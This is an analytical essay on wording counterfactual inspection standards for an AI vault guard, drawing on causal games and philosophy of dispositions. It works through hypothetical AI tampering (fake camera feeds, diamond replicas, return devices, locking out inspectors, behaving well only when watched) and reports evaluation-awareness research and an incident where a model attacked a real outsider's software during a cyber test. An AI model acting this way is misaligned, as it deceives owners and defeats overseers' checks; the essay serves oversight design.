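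Lucas and Kemp found something similar. In their task, either of two very common hormones was enough to produce a third, and a mouse had none of the three. When people supposed that the third had been present, they judged each of the other two more likely present than absent, though one alone would have been enough to produce it.

This is a problem for a standard that only tells labelers to imagine the closest world, since they may not look for the smallest change at all. It is also a reason to avoid tangled negatives. "Had the guard and the drone not both stayed away" can lead people to picture both visiting, and the drone's flight plan would warn the AI. On Ciardelli and colleagues' proposal, the drafter needs to make the schedule part of the background that labelers hold fixed.

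### Nothing in the machines expects an inspector

The vault's AI leaves the diamond alone because it expects an inspector. No component, hormone or switch in these experiments acts on a forecast of the event in the "if" clause, and Chuck shoots because Anne signals, whatever he thinks Bob will do. The experiments therefore don't tell us how people handle counterfactuals about behavior that depends on such a forecast.

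How the questioner thinks of the AI could affect which reading they intend. Someone who thinks of it as watchful may find it hard to imagine an inspector arriving without its knowledge, and so assume that it knew about the inspection and behaved. If they think of it as a thief, they may take the theft as given and be suspicious of any story in which it didn't happen. An experiment could test for these effects by describing the same vault twice, with a clever AI in one version and a simple mechanical interlock in the other, and asking what an inspector would have found.

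How people read a sentence is also different from what they want to learn from the answer. The vault's owner wants to know whether the diamond is still there. If most people read the clause in a way that makes the answer "yes" even when the diamond is gone, that is a reason to rewrite the clause rather than accept the "yes".

### Three wordings

None of these experiments compares the following phrases, so the readings in this table are an inference from the results for similar wording.

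| Wording | Nearest wording tested | Reading it invites | Report on the actual day |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If we find that someone inspected" | A hormone "observed" to be absent | Backtracking: the visit is evidence about the schedule | Probably "present" |
| "Had an inspection been scheduled" | Component A "had not operated" | A change to the schedule itself | "Present" |
| "Had someone walked in unannounced at noon, with everything before that as it was" | A component "had failed" or "were prevented" | Intervention on the visit alone | "Missing" |

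A question beginning "If we find" is about what to believe on learning of a visit, and the sensible answer depends on how visits usually come about. "Had an inspection been scheduled" is clearer. Only the schedule's own background variable is upstream of it in the model, so intervention and backtracking give the same answer, as they do for component A in the machines. However, this wording is about a day on which the AI had a warning.

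The long wording is clumsy, but each part has a purpose. "Walked in unannounced" gives the visit a local explanation, as "failed" does for a broken component, so there is less reason to look for one on the calendar. "At noon" fixes when the change happens. "With everything before that as it was" is meant to stop people from letting unrelated facts change as well, a drift that Lucas and Kemp measured.

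Even this won't work on everyone, since 11% of the rocketship students didn't say yes when the question used "prevented". It would be worth giving labelers a practice case with a known answer and asking them whether the AI's calendar would have been any different. The calendar question should come after they record what the inspector finds, because asking it earlier may cause the backtracking it is meant to detect.

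## Deciding whether the AI's own actions stay fixed

A labeler can know exactly which visit a clause describes and still not know how to answer, because the AI might have behaved differently in the imagined situation. Whoever writes the standard has to decide whether to hold fixed the AI's action, only its policy, or neither.

### Action, policy or neither

If we set S = 1 on the actual day and leave the equation for A alone, we hold only the AI's policy fixed, and the inspector reports that the diamond is present. To hold the AI's action fixed, we must also intervene on A, replacing its equation with the value it actually had (A = 1). The inspector then reports that the diamond is missing.

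The fixed value has to be whatever the AI actually did. The clause "with the diamond removed" works on the actual day, but on a day when the AI was honest, the imagined inspector would report a theft that never happened. If A keeps its actual value, setting S = 1 gives the true answer in all eight contexts, just as setting I = 1 does. Fixing the action therefore protects against a badly chosen antecedent. In this model, a clause that sets only I doesn't need that protection, because A doesn't depend on I.

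The vault model cannot determine what happens if the AI's policy is allowed to change, because it takes the equation for A as given and includes no reason why the AI follows that rule rather than another.

### Making the policy a variable

*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes *causal games*, which are causal models in which some variables are decisions and others are payoffs. A decision has no equation until an agent chooses one, called a decision rule, which turns what the agent observes into an action. An agent's policy is the set of its decision rules.

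Hammond and colleagues then give every variable a *mechanism variable*, which determines how that variable depends on its causes. For a decision, this is the decision rule. For any other variable, it is the probabilities of its values given its causes. Arrows from these mechanisms into a decision rule show what the agent takes into account when choosing that rule. A *rationality relation* specifies which rules the agent might choose, for example those with the highest expected payoff. It can allow more than one, since an agent may be indifferent between them.

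*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses a closely related model and a very small example. A mouse stands in the middle of three squares. There is cheese in the right-hand square with probability 0.9, and otherwise in the left. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse ends up on the opposite side from the one it chose. If it heads right, it finds the cheese 70% of the time. Suppose someone reverses the odds, so that the cheese is usually on the left. A mouse that doesn't know about the change still heads right and finds the cheese only 30% of the time. A mouse that knows about the change heads left and finds it 70% of the time.

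The uninformed mouse underwent a *post-policy* intervention, one that takes effect after the agent has settled its policy. The informed mouse underwent a *pre-policy* intervention, so it could adapt. Answering a post-policy question means calculating the agents' policies and then changing the situation. The order is reversed for a pre-policy question.

Hammond and colleagues stress that pre-policy and post-policy interventions differ in what the agents know, not in timing, despite their names. An inspection the owner planned a year ago is still post-policy if the AI doesn't know about it.

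### A thief that knows the odds

To apply this to the vault, suppose the AI can't see the schedule but knows the probability p that somebody inspects on any given day. It gains 10 if it removes the diamond and nobody inspects, loses 40 if an inspector catches it, and gets 0 if it leaves the diamond alone. Its expected payoff from removing the diamond is

10 × (1 − p) − 40 × p = 10 − 50p,

which is positive whenever p is below 0.2.

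| Probability of inspection | Expected payoff from removal | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.5 | Removes the diamond |
| 0.10 | 5 | Removes the diamond |
| 0.15 | 2.5 | Removes the diamond |
| 0.20 | 0 | Either |
| 0.30 | −5 | Leaves it |
| 1 | −40 | Leaves it |

Let p be 0.1, and suppose nobody inspects today and the AI has removed the diamond. A post-policy inspection puts a person in the vault without changing the AI's decision, so the person finds an empty pedestal. If the AI had known that an inspection was certain, it would have left the diamond alone, and the person would have found it.

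The two versions of the vault divide the options differently:

| | Action fixed | Only the policy fixed | Neither fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI reads the schedule, and the clause sets S = 1 | missing | present | no answer until someone adds the AI's payoffs |
| AI knows only p = 0.1, and the clause sets I = 1 | missing | missing | present, if the AI knows the inspection is certain |

The condition in the last cell matters because "had a human inspected" could also describe a world where inspections were slightly more common and one happened today. If the owner had raised p to 0.15 and told the AI, removing the diamond would still have been worth 2.5, and today's inspector would have found the diamond missing. So letting the policy change doesn't guarantee the answer "present", and a pre-policy clause has to state what the AI would have known.

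It also isn't always obvious what belongs to the AI's policy. If the AI looks up the current value of p every morning, its policy is "remove the diamond whenever p is below 0.2". Under that fixed policy, the AI leaves the diamond in place when inspection is certain, so the answer is "present". If p shaped the AI's behavior during training and the AI no longer checks it, its policy is "remove the diamond", and the answer is "missing". A standard that holds the policy fixed therefore needs a list of the AI's inputs.

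The pre-policy reading is stranger for a trained AI than it looks in the table. Kenton and colleagues point out that a policy learned by reinforcement learning is usually frozen once training ends. It won't adapt to a later change in its environment, although training would have produced a different policy if the change had come earlier. They compare this to a thermostat whose heater somebody rewires to cool the room. The thermostat carries on as before, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the rewiring.

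In the repeated version of the mouse example, a pre-policy intervention applies in every episode, so the mouse can learn from it, while a post-policy intervention applies in one episode after learning has settled. For a trained vault AI, "had it known that inspections were certain" therefore refers to a history in which inspectors turned up throughout training and training produced a different AI, which is very different from a question about one diamond at noon. A language model is a partial exception because it can respond to a message about inspections without retraining, but the message is an input and the policy stays the same.

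### What "the same policy" leaves open

A policy can involve chance. Suppose the AI removes the diamond half the time, whether or not a visit is scheduled, and it removed the diamond today, when no visit was scheduled. If a single coin toss settles what it does in either case, it would certainly have removed the diamond if a visit had been scheduled. If it makes a separate toss for each case, the chance is 50%. We can't tell these two policies apart from any record of the AI's behavior, because each day we see what it does in only one of the two cases.

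Hammond and colleagues note that there are typically infinitely many ways to produce the same probabilities from a deterministic rule and a random input, and that the choice can change the answer to a counterfactual. They treat the random draws as independent whenever the agent observes something different or uses a different rule. Under this convention, an unannounced visit leaves today's draw in place because the AI has observed nothing new, so the diamond is still gone. A scheduled visit requires a new draw. Many AI systems choose their outputs partly at random, so this is another reason to prefer the unannounced visit.

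Another gap appears where the policy covers situations that never come up. Hammond and colleagues describe a hiring game in which a worker, who may be hard-working or lazy, decides whether to go to university. The firm's hiring system is given the worker's education but not their temperament. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and studying subtracts 1 or 2 depending on temperament, or 1.5 on average. In one equilibrium, nobody goes to university and the firm hires everyone. Since the firm never meets a graduate, its rule for graduates can be anything, including rejecting them all.

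If somebody secretly sends the worker to university, the worker may end up with no job and an average payoff of −1.5. If the firm knows that every worker goes, it hires them all, and the average payoff is 3.5. The low figure comes from a part of its policy that the firm had never used.

The vault AI's rule for scheduled days could be equally arbitrary. If nobody has ever scheduled a visit, neither training nor experience has given the AI a reason to behave in any particular way when a visit is scheduled. "Present" then rests on a guess about how the AI would act in a situation it has never faced.

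Pre-policy counterfactuals raise a further problem when several policies are equally rational. At p = 0.2 the AI is indifferent, and suppose it took the diamond. Would the diamond be gone if the owner had bought a different brand of camera, one that made no difference to the AI's payoffs? Hammond and colleagues describe two principles for such cases:

- The *simplicity principle* works out every policy afresh after the intervention. Leaving the diamond is as rational as taking it, so both "gone" and "there" come back as possible answers.
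- The *closest possible world principle* keeps as much as it can of what we know about the actual policies. The camera's brand has no bearing on the AI's choice, so the diamond is still gone.

They use the simplicity principle for most of their paper because it is easier to compute and closer to earlier work, though they admit that it can throw away information. This is a serious drawback for an inspection standard, because here the principle throws away the fact that the AI is a thief.

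### Warning one AI and not the other

A site may have several AIs, and they may not all hear about the inspection. Hammond and colleagues assume that an intervention is visible either to every agent or to none. Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, drop that assumption and let each agent know about any subset of the changes. They prove that four basic operations are enough to build any intervention: fixing an ordinary variable, fixing a mechanism, adding a variable and removing one. They also prove that one can always arrange these operations in stages so that each agent's knowledge matches the state of the game at some stage.

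Suppose a vault AI decides whether to take the diamond, with the same payoffs as before, and a camera AI decides whether to play a recording. The camera AI gains 2 from a recording that nobody checks and loses 8 if an inspector catches it playing one. Without a recording, staff would notice a theft at once. Inspections happen with probability 0.1, and we want to know what an inspector would find if only the camera AI had a warning. The method of Mishra and colleagues goes like this:

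1. Solve the game without the inspection. The camera AI expects 2 × 0.9 − 8 × 0.1 = 1 from playing the recording, so it plays it. The vault AI relies on this and takes the diamond.
2. Fix the vault AI's policy, because it learns nothing more.
3. Make the inspection certain and let the camera AI respond. A recording would now cost it 8, so it shows the live picture.

The inspector finds an empty pedestal, and so does anyone watching the screen. The other cases work the same way:

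| Who knows about the inspection | Vault AI | What the screen shows | Inspector's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Takes the diamond | Diamond (recording) | missing |
| Camera AI only | Takes the diamond | Empty pedestal | missing |
| Vault AI only | Leaves it | Diamond (recording) | present |
| Both | Leaves it | Diamond (live) | present |

What the inspector finds depends only on whether the vault AI knows about the inspection. A standard for the diamond could therefore say that no system able to move the diamond knows about the inspection. It should also rule out the vault AI learning of the inspection from other systems on the site. For example, if the camera AI has been warned, the vault AI might find out by detecting that the camera has gone live.

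Partial knowledge can also make a well-meant change backfire. In Mishra and colleagues' version of the prisoner's dilemma, Alice and Bob each defect and together serve four years in jail. Someone then tells Alice, but not Bob, that both will go free if both cooperate. Alice now sees two reasonable ways to play and cooperates half the time, while Bob still defects, so their expected total rises to four and a half years. An owner who tells only some of the site's systems about a new inspection program can't assume that the result will lie between those of telling none of them and telling all of them.

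### Should the action stay fixed?

The owner asked where the diamond is. It is also useful to know whether the AI would have behaved well if a human had been watching, but that is a fact about the AI, and it could be true even if the diamond is no longer in the vault. Holding the AI's actions fixed keeps the question about what actually happened in the vault that day.

A standard that holds only the AI's policy fixed and imagines a visit the AI can see coming also creates a bad incentive. An AI that steals from the vault still gets the answer "present" every day as long as it recognizes inspectors and behaves for them, and its record looks safer as it gets better at recognizing them.

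However, an action can stop making sense once the situation changes. At 9:00 the AI sent a robot arm along a rail to the pedestal. If the imagined inspector is standing on the rail at that time, we must choose between holding fixed the commands to the arm, which would now hit the inspector, and holding fixed the removal of the diamond, which would now need different commands. An AI that steals with an inspection on its calendar is also breaking its own rule, so it is unclear what else it would do.

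These are mostly reasons to choose a modest antecedent. If the inspector arrives at noon and everything before noon stays as it was, the arm has finished its work and nothing the AI did that morning looks odd. The AI's conduct around the visit still needs care. On the actual day it opened the door for nobody, so a clause that holds literally all of its actions fixed leaves the inspector standing in the corridor. It may also react once the person is inside, by returning the diamond or by interfering with the report. The clause can deal with this by stipulating that the inspector gets in, and that from then until the report is complete the AI does nothing in response. (Devices that the AI set up earlier, and that work without it, need separate treatment.)

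Another objection is that auditors sometimes need to know how the AI would adapt to inspections, as when a site manager is deciding how many to pay for. If the AI gains g from an undetected theft and loses l when an inspector catches it, it stops stealing once the chance of an inspection, p, is above g / (g + l). With the numbers above, that is one day in five. If the loss were 90 instead of 40, it would be one day in ten, so a larger penalty could replace half the inspections. Only a pre-policy calculation shows this. With the action held fixed, inspections look useless as a deterrent because the diamond is always already gone.

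"Is the diamond still in the vault?" and "Would regular inspections have kept it there?" are both legitimate questions, but they need separate lines on the form. The first requires holding the AI's action fixed, while the second requires letting its policy change and stating how often people would inspect and what the AI would know about the inspections. If one clause covers both questions, an auditor who hears "yes" can't tell whether the diamond is safe or only would have been safe with regular inspections.

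### Evidence that conduct changes under observation

The choice matters because machines can behave differently when someone is checking. The best-known example, which involves no AI, is from Volkswagen. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the company had fitted diesel cars with software that recognized an official emissions test and turned on the full emissions controls only during the test. In normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

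For one of these cars on an ordinary road, an inspector would have measured clean exhaust if we hold only the car's policy fixed and suppose an official test, but dirty exhaust if we hold its actual operation fixed. Researchers at West Virginia University had already exposed this gap by driving cars on real roads with portable measuring equipment, which was in effect an inspection the software didn't recognize.

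Researchers say a language model shows *evaluation awareness* when its reasoning or answers depend on cues that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. Needham and colleagues (2025), as described in *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), found that leading models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use better than chance, but the best of them did worse than a simple human baseline.

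An AI can recognize a test without acting on it. In the vault model, the AI might read S and still have an equation for A that ignores it. Schoen and colleagues (2025) tested this more directly by editing the models' written reasoning. Inserting or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often the models took covert actions, according to the summary in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). This resembles an intervention on what the AI believes about S, and A changed as a result. The same paper cites Aranguri and Bloom (2026) for the finding that models which voice such suspicions often behave more safely, though this is only a correlation.

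Telling a model that nobody is testing it doesn't reliably make it believe this. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) describes experiments in which models were told in their instructions that they were dealing with real users, but still indicated, with a probability between 15% and 55%, that they were in an evaluation. The style of the prompts could outweigh the explicit statement. Similarly, an operator can set the inspection schedule to 0 by leaving the calendar blank, but the AI may still suspect a visit.

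### The replays of October 2026

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, studied a case where changing a model's information made much less difference than one might expect. In July 2026 it was testing the cybersecurity skills of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network, but the model also had access to the real internet. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it tried to slip malicious code into a software project whose maintainer had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, the model had treated the maintainer as part of the simulation.

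In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident offline, starting just before the model submitted the malicious code. They made up to 16 edits to the summary of earlier work that the model was continuing from. The edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the internet was real. A simulator then supplied the results of the model's actions for up to 50 turns.

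Mythos 5 carried on with the attack in every observed sample, even with all 16 edits. It still attacked in 3 of 25 samples after a section was added telling it not to. But when it was asked directly about the situation, about four edits were enough for it to say, more often than not, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope.

A replay like this is close to a counterfactual with only the policy held fixed, since the model is the same and its information is different. But the model's random choices are new in each replay, so replays can show how often the policy leads to an attack given the new information, but not what the original run would have done. The model's answers also didn't match its behavior. On this evidence, asking an AI about its policy isn't a reliable way to learn it, and one has to run the policy and observe what the AI does.

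The edits changed facts about the target, though, and included nothing about whether anyone was checking the model's conduct, so they are not evidence that Mythos 5 would ignore an inspector.

Järviniemi and colleagues looked at that issue in a separate set of 100 simulated scenarios. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Among newer Claude models, Opus 5 did so in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models also suspected much more often that somebody was testing their alignment, a possibility that Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. The researchers say they cannot confidently tell whether the newer models are better behaved or better at spotting the test.

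Scheduled inspections of the vault leave the same puzzle unsolved, however many the operators carry out, because an honest AI and a thieving AI that knows the schedule both pass them.

A model may behave better in a test than in real use if it thinks somebody is checking its alignment, but worse if it thinks its surroundings are fake, because nobody real would get hurt. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, and it attempted delivery in 32%. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore hesitate to infer from the 32% figure what it would do on the real internet. A single variable for "the AI suspects an inspection" would merge these two beliefs, even though they can have opposite effects on its behavior.

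## Checking a standard against tampering cases

The vault model is an easy test for an inspection standard. In the model, nothing in the building responds to an unannounced visitor, a visit never moves the diamond, the inspector never makes a mistake, and anyone who comes to inspect gets in. A capable AI could break every one of these assumptions, so whoever writes a standard should try it on cases where they fail.

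### How to run the check

Every case below starts from the same day. Nobody schedules an inspection, nobody visits, the AI acts at 9:00, and the question is whether the diamond is in the vault at noon. The check has three steps:

1. State the true answer, which is the actual value of G at noon.
2. Work out what the inspector would report under the standard.
3. If the report differs from the truth, find the assumption responsible.

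For the last step, it helps to note whether the diamond is there when the imagined inspector looks. If this differs from the true answer, the imagined visit has changed the vault. If it agrees with the true answer but the report is wrong, the inspector has made a mistake.

A correct answer needs checking too, because a standard that always gives "present" is right whenever the diamond is there. Rerunning the case with the diamond's presence or absence reversed shows whether the answer changes.

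These are the five standards to test:

- *Closest world.* History stays as it was until shortly before noon, when a guard down the corridor decides to look in, as in Lewis's ranking.
- *Set I.* An intervention puts a person in the vault at noon.
- *Set S.* An intervention puts an inspection on the schedule at 8:00.
- *Backtracking.* Every equation stays in force. U_S and U_I flip with probabilities 0.09 and 0.01, as before, and U_T stays at 1.
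- *Set I, AI fixed.* An intervention puts a person in the vault at noon, and from then on the AI does only what it actually did.

### A fake picture and a real diamond

At 9:00 the AI starts playing a recording of the pedestal to hide a theft it plans for 12:30. The vault model can't describe this case because its single variable A covers both the theft and the recording. We have to use A for the theft alone and add a variable F for the recording. At noon F = 1 and A = 0, so the true answer is "present".

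All five standards give "present", since anyone who goes in at noon finds the diamond. A labeler who knows about the recording may still want to answer "no", because the AI is plainly up to something. But that would answer a different question, whether the screen is showing the room live. (An inspector could get that one wrong, since the picture and the pedestal look alike. They would have to wave a hand in front of the camera.)

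Two of the five correct answers are worth little, because if the AI had taken the diamond at 9:00, setting S would still give "present" and backtracking would still give it with a probability of 91%.

This case tests timing. Suppose the clause is only "had a human inspected the vault today". On Lewis's ranking, a world is closer the longer it perfectly matches actual history, so the closest worlds are those where the visit comes as late in the day as possible. A guard who looks in just before midnight finds a bare pedestal, and the answer to a question about noon becomes "missing". Interventions have the same gap, because "I = 1" doesn't specify when the person is in the vault. The clause therefore has to specify the time of the inspection.

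The standard also has to limit how early the imagined history may diverge from the real one. Suppose the AI takes the diamond at 11:30, and the nearest inspector would have to set out at 11:00. The imagined history then diverges before the theft, and an AI that learns of the journey may leave the diamond alone. The operators can't choose a point of divergence after the theft, because they don't know when or whether it happened. The best they can do is keep the time between the divergence and the inspection as short as possible.

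### The AI sees the guard coming

In this case the AI moves the diamond to the next room at 9:00. It has a camera in the corridor and can put the diamond back in one minute, while the guard needs two minutes to reach the vault. Nobody is coming at noon, so the diamond is still in the next room then and the true answer is "missing".

As with the visitor whose car the AI could see, the closest world gives "present" and setting I gives "missing". Fixing the AI's later actions as well still gives "missing". Setting S gives "present", because the AI never takes the diamond. Backtracking now gives "present" with certainty, up from 91%, because even an unannounced visitor has to use the corridor.

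Philosophers know this problem from their work on *dispositions*, which are tendencies such as the fragility of a glass. A simple theory holds that a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. Lewis, in *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), accepts C. B. Martin's refutation of that theory and illustrates it with a sorcerer who is fond of one fragile glass. The sorcerer leaves the glass as it is, but watches it and would cast a spell to make it sturdy the moment anything struck it. The glass wouldn't break if struck, yet it is just as fragile as the others from the same production line. Philosophers call a disposition *finkish* if it would vanish when put to the test.

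Lewis counts the glass as fragile because it is an exact duplicate of unprotected glasses, and he holds that exact duplicates under the same laws have the same dispositions. A similar argument works well for the vault. Suppose two vaults have equally bare pedestals, but one is run by an AI that watches the corridor and the other is run by nobody. "Is the diamond in the vault?" should have the same answer for both, because what the AI is prepared to do doesn't change what is on the pedestal.

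Lewis also considers a version in which the object "sees" the test coming because some earlier event causes both the test and the change. He allows that a defender of the simple theory can reply that holding the actual past fixed up to the test leaves out the earlier event and its side effects. Setting I does this. The closest-world standard can't, because the guard's walk, which warns the AI, falls in Lewis's transition period.

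A standard based on closest worlds must therefore specify which traces of the approach reach the AI. These can come from the corridor camera, the badge reader, the lights that come on by themselves, and the guard's empty chair, which a camera at the other end of the building might show. A clause that blanks all these sensors would create a new trace, since an AI may well notice a dead camera. A better clause would have the sensors keep sending what they sent in the actual world.

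So far, holding the AI's later actions fixed hasn't changed the answer. It does when there is no corridor camera and the AI first notices the person in the doorway, with just enough time to drop the diamond through a hatch in the ceiling before the person reaches the pedestal. Setting I then gives "present", because the inspection itself warns the AI. Only the standard that stops the AI from reacting gives "missing".

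### A device that returns the diamond

Now suppose the AI takes the diamond to the next room at 9:00 and installs a tube that will shoot it back onto the pedestal when the vault door opens. After that the AI does nothing. At noon the diamond is still in the next room, so the true answer is "missing".

We now need two variables for the diamond, one for noon and one for the moment of the look:

G_look = 1 if G_noon = 1, or if the device is in place and I = 1; otherwise 0.

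In the original vault model, an inspection had no effect on the diamond. In this case it does, and all five standards give "present". Holding the AI's actions fixed doesn't help, because the AI takes no later action that could be held fixed. Imagining the vault without the device isn't safe either, because the AI might then have judged the theft too risky and left the diamond alone, and we would be asking about a day without a theft.

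Martin's own example is a nearly identical machine. His *electro-fink* is connected to a dead wire and makes the wire live the instant a conductor touches it. Anyone who tests the wire finds it live, though it was dead until the test. Lewis points out that the reverse version, which cuts the current at a touch, could simply be a fast circuit breaker.

His repair adds a condition to the test. As *Lewis' conditional analysis of dispositions revisited and revised* simplifies it, an object has a disposition if it has some intrinsic property B because of which it would give the response if the test took place and the object kept B. The fuller version in *On Two Recent Defenses of The Simple Conditional Analysis of Disposition-Ascriptions* specifies that the object keeps B until a stated later time. For the vault, the clause becomes "had a person looked, and had the contents of the vault stayed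 as they were at noon until the person finished". The device then delivers nothing, and the person reports the diamond missing.

A developer might protest that the contents would *not* have stayed as they were, since the device works perfectly. Lewis's answer is that both of these can be true:

- If a person had opened the door, the pedestal would not have stayed bare.
- If a person had opened the door and the pedestal had stayed bare, the person would have reported the diamond missing.

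The supposition in the longer sentence is more far-fetched, but nothing forbids us to consider it.

A sensible list of things for the clause to freeze includes the diamond (wherever it is), everything in the vault, and any equipment that could alter the scene or the person during the visit, such as a projector or a gas canister that the door sets off. Freezing only the diamond would still let the tube deliver a glass copy, and freezing everything would keep the door shut and stop light from reaching anyone's eyes.

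The same kind of rigging can defeat a different test for tampering, which checks what a slightly different plan would have shown. The Alignment Research Center imagines an AI that first commits to a hash, a short code computed from its next 50,000 actions, and then installs a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its actions match the code. If any action had been different, the device would have stopped the AI and no tampering would have happened, so comparing the actual plan with nearby ones doesn't reveal the tampering.

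### A replica on the pedestal

This time the AI swaps the diamond for a good replica at 9:00. The true answer is "missing", but all five standards give "present" because the inspector glances at the pedestal and reports a diamond. If we set S, the AI never makes the swap and the inspector sees the real diamond. Under backtracking, the inspector probably had an appointment, so again there was no swap, but even an unannounced inspector would report a diamond. Under the other three standards, the inspector sees the vault just as it was at noon and is wrong about it, so the assumption at fault is R = G.

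Freezing the vault can't fix this, since the replica is already part of what we freeze. *Lewis's revised conditional analysis revisited* (Gundersen 2017) examines the same limitation in Lewis's repair. The repair handles finkish dispositions, but other philosophers argue that it still fails for *mimics*, where something produces the response without the disposition, and *masks*, where something blocks the response even though the disposition is present. The replica is a mimic, and a cloth that hides a real diamond from the inspector would be a mask.

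The remedy here is a better inspector. Friedl and colleagues use causal models to describe what an instrument adds. Astronomers had worked out from the orbit of Uranus that Neptune must exist, but none had observed it until Johann Gottfried Galle looked through a Fraunhofer telescope in September 1846. In the model, the telescope gives Galle's judgment a new direct cause. Similarly, a glance makes R depend on how the stone looks, and a thermal probe makes R depend on how the stone conducts heat.

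In another of their examples, a person receives every reading from a drone's laser scanner but can't interpret any of them, while the AI can infer the shapes of objects from the same data. A clause that gives the inspector a probe should therefore also specify that the inspector knows how to use it.

A better inspector can make the closest-world standard worse. If the jeweler lives across town, the AI has more time to notice the journey and put the real diamond back, and the jeweler's careful test then confirms that the diamond is real. Setting I involves no journey, so the AI gets no warning and the answer is "missing".

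Improving the inspector also has no natural stopping point. A thermal probe distinguishes diamond from glass, but moissanite can pass the same test. A jeweler with a record of the stone's flaws would catch moissanite and most other diamonds, but not a copy with the same flaws. If the inspector broke an egg, the tiny machines that the Alignment Research Center imagines could even supply the sound of the shell cracking and then produce a yolk.

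Some entrants in the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest proposed using a sequence of increasingly careful judges, in the hope that training on the early ones would generalize to the truth. The center objects that training might instead produce an imitation of some later judge in the sequence, who is better than any judge in the data but can still miss some tampering. A standard that refers to "an expert inspector" has the same weakness, because an expert's judgment is also limited and doesn't guarantee the truth.

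One could also ask a second AI to design a test that would expose the fake. The Alignment Research Center points out that such an AI might propose an "experiment" that does its own tampering and then produces convincing evidence of a problem where there was none. Trusting only short experiments doesn't solve this. Suppose tampering that took 10N + 100 steps can be undone in N. Simple tampering of 200 steps then takes 10 steps to undo, but elaborate tampering of 3,100 steps takes 300, which is more than simple tampering takes to carry out. A rule that relies on short experiments would then pass the most heavily tampered vaults. The clause should therefore name the instruments and say that they didn't come from an AI with a stake in the result.

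A commenter on the Alignment Research Center's post suggests that swapping the diamond for a copy may not matter if no inspector could ever tell the two apart, provided the tampering hasn't affected people's sanity. In reply, the center asks instead whether the AI ever gives "an unambiguously wrong answer to a straightforward question despite knowing better". By that test the swap matters, because the owner's diamond is in a thief's bag and the AI knows it.

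Some cases are borderline, though. Christiano and colleagues count a quick swap as a central example of undetectable robbery, but not the replacement of a diamond's atoms one by one over many years. A standard can leave the slow replacement undecided without much harm.

### The AI controls the door

In the last case the AI takes the diamond at 9:00 and also runs the lock, which opens only when the diamond is on the pedestal. The true answer is "missing". The vault model let anyone in who came to inspect, but now the equation for I has an extra condition:

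I = 1 if G = 1, and either S = 1 or U_I = 1; otherwise 0.

The diamond's presence is now one of the causes of the inspection. Setting I to 1 replaces the equation for I, so the person is inside regardless of the lock and reports the diamond missing. Fixing the AI's later actions gives the same result, provided the clause makes an exception for letting the person in.

The closest world needs two small miracles, one to get the guard out of the chair and another to make the latch slip, while a scheduled visit needs only one. The guard's world is still closer because the ranking puts perfect match ahead of the number of small miracles, so the answer is "missing". This supports Lewis's order of priorities, because a labeler who simply counted miracles would choose the scheduled visit and record "present".

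If we set S, the AI leaves the diamond alone, the lock opens and the answer is "present". Backtracking also gives "present", whatever the flip probabilities, because with every equation in force a person can be inside only if the diamond is too. Restricting the change to U_I helped in the original model but doesn't here, because an unannounced visitor is now locked out and the standard gives no answer.

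Records of real inspections have the same problem. Suppose people try to enter on 20 days, the AI admits them on 12, and all 12 visitors report a diamond. A log of completed inspections would show nothing wrong because it leaves out the eight refusals, which are the evidence of theft. A standard should therefore specify who controls entry and require the operators to record each refusal. For the imagined visit, it can stipulate that the person uses a mechanical key that the AI cannot block.

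### The results

The table includes the version of the corridor case in which the AI first notices the person in the doorway.

| Case | True answer | Closest world | Set I | Set S | Backtracking | Set I, AI fixed | What the clause must specify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake picture, real diamond | present | present | present | present | present | present | The time of the look, and when history may start to differ |
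| AI sees the guard in the corridor | missing | present | missing | present | present | missing | Which traces of the approach reach the AI |
| AI first sees the person in the doorway | missing | present | present | present | present | missing | What the AI may do during the visit |
| Device returns the diamond | missing | present | present | present | present | present | What stays frozen until the look is over |
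| Replica, and an inspector who only glances | missing | present | present | present | present | present | The inspector's skill and instruments |
| AI controls the door | missing | missing | missing | present | present | missing | Who controls entry |

Setting S and backtracking give "present" in every row, so they are right only when the diamond is there. The other standards do better, but none gives the right answer for the device or the replica.

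A clause that makes all the repairs might read: "Suppose a jeweler with a thermal probe and a record of the stone's flaws had been standing at the pedestal at noon, let in by someone other than the AI. Suppose also that everything before noon had been as it actually was, and that the vault's contents and the diamond had stayed where they were until the jeweler finished. What would the jeweler have reported?" If we read it as an intervention, the clause gives the true answer in every row. It can still fail if the replica is good enough to fool the jeweler.

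### Hidden sensors

An owner could try to get the benefit of a surprise visitor by permanently installing a second, hidden camera. One proposal is to train the AI to predict only the original camera, and to show people the footage from both before they answer questions about the vault. The hidden camera is called a *hold-out* sensor, after the data that researchers keep back from training to test a model.

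The Alignment Research Center doubts that the camera would stay secret. The AI might notice it, or infer its likely location from the owner's past behavior. A reporter could then become a better human simulator, one that predicts the readings of all the sensors and gives the answer a person would reach from the full set. It needn't know which sensors exist, because when in doubt it can predict what a sensor would show and add that to what the simulated person sees. This is the same problem as in the corridor case, with the installation of the camera in place of the guard's approach.

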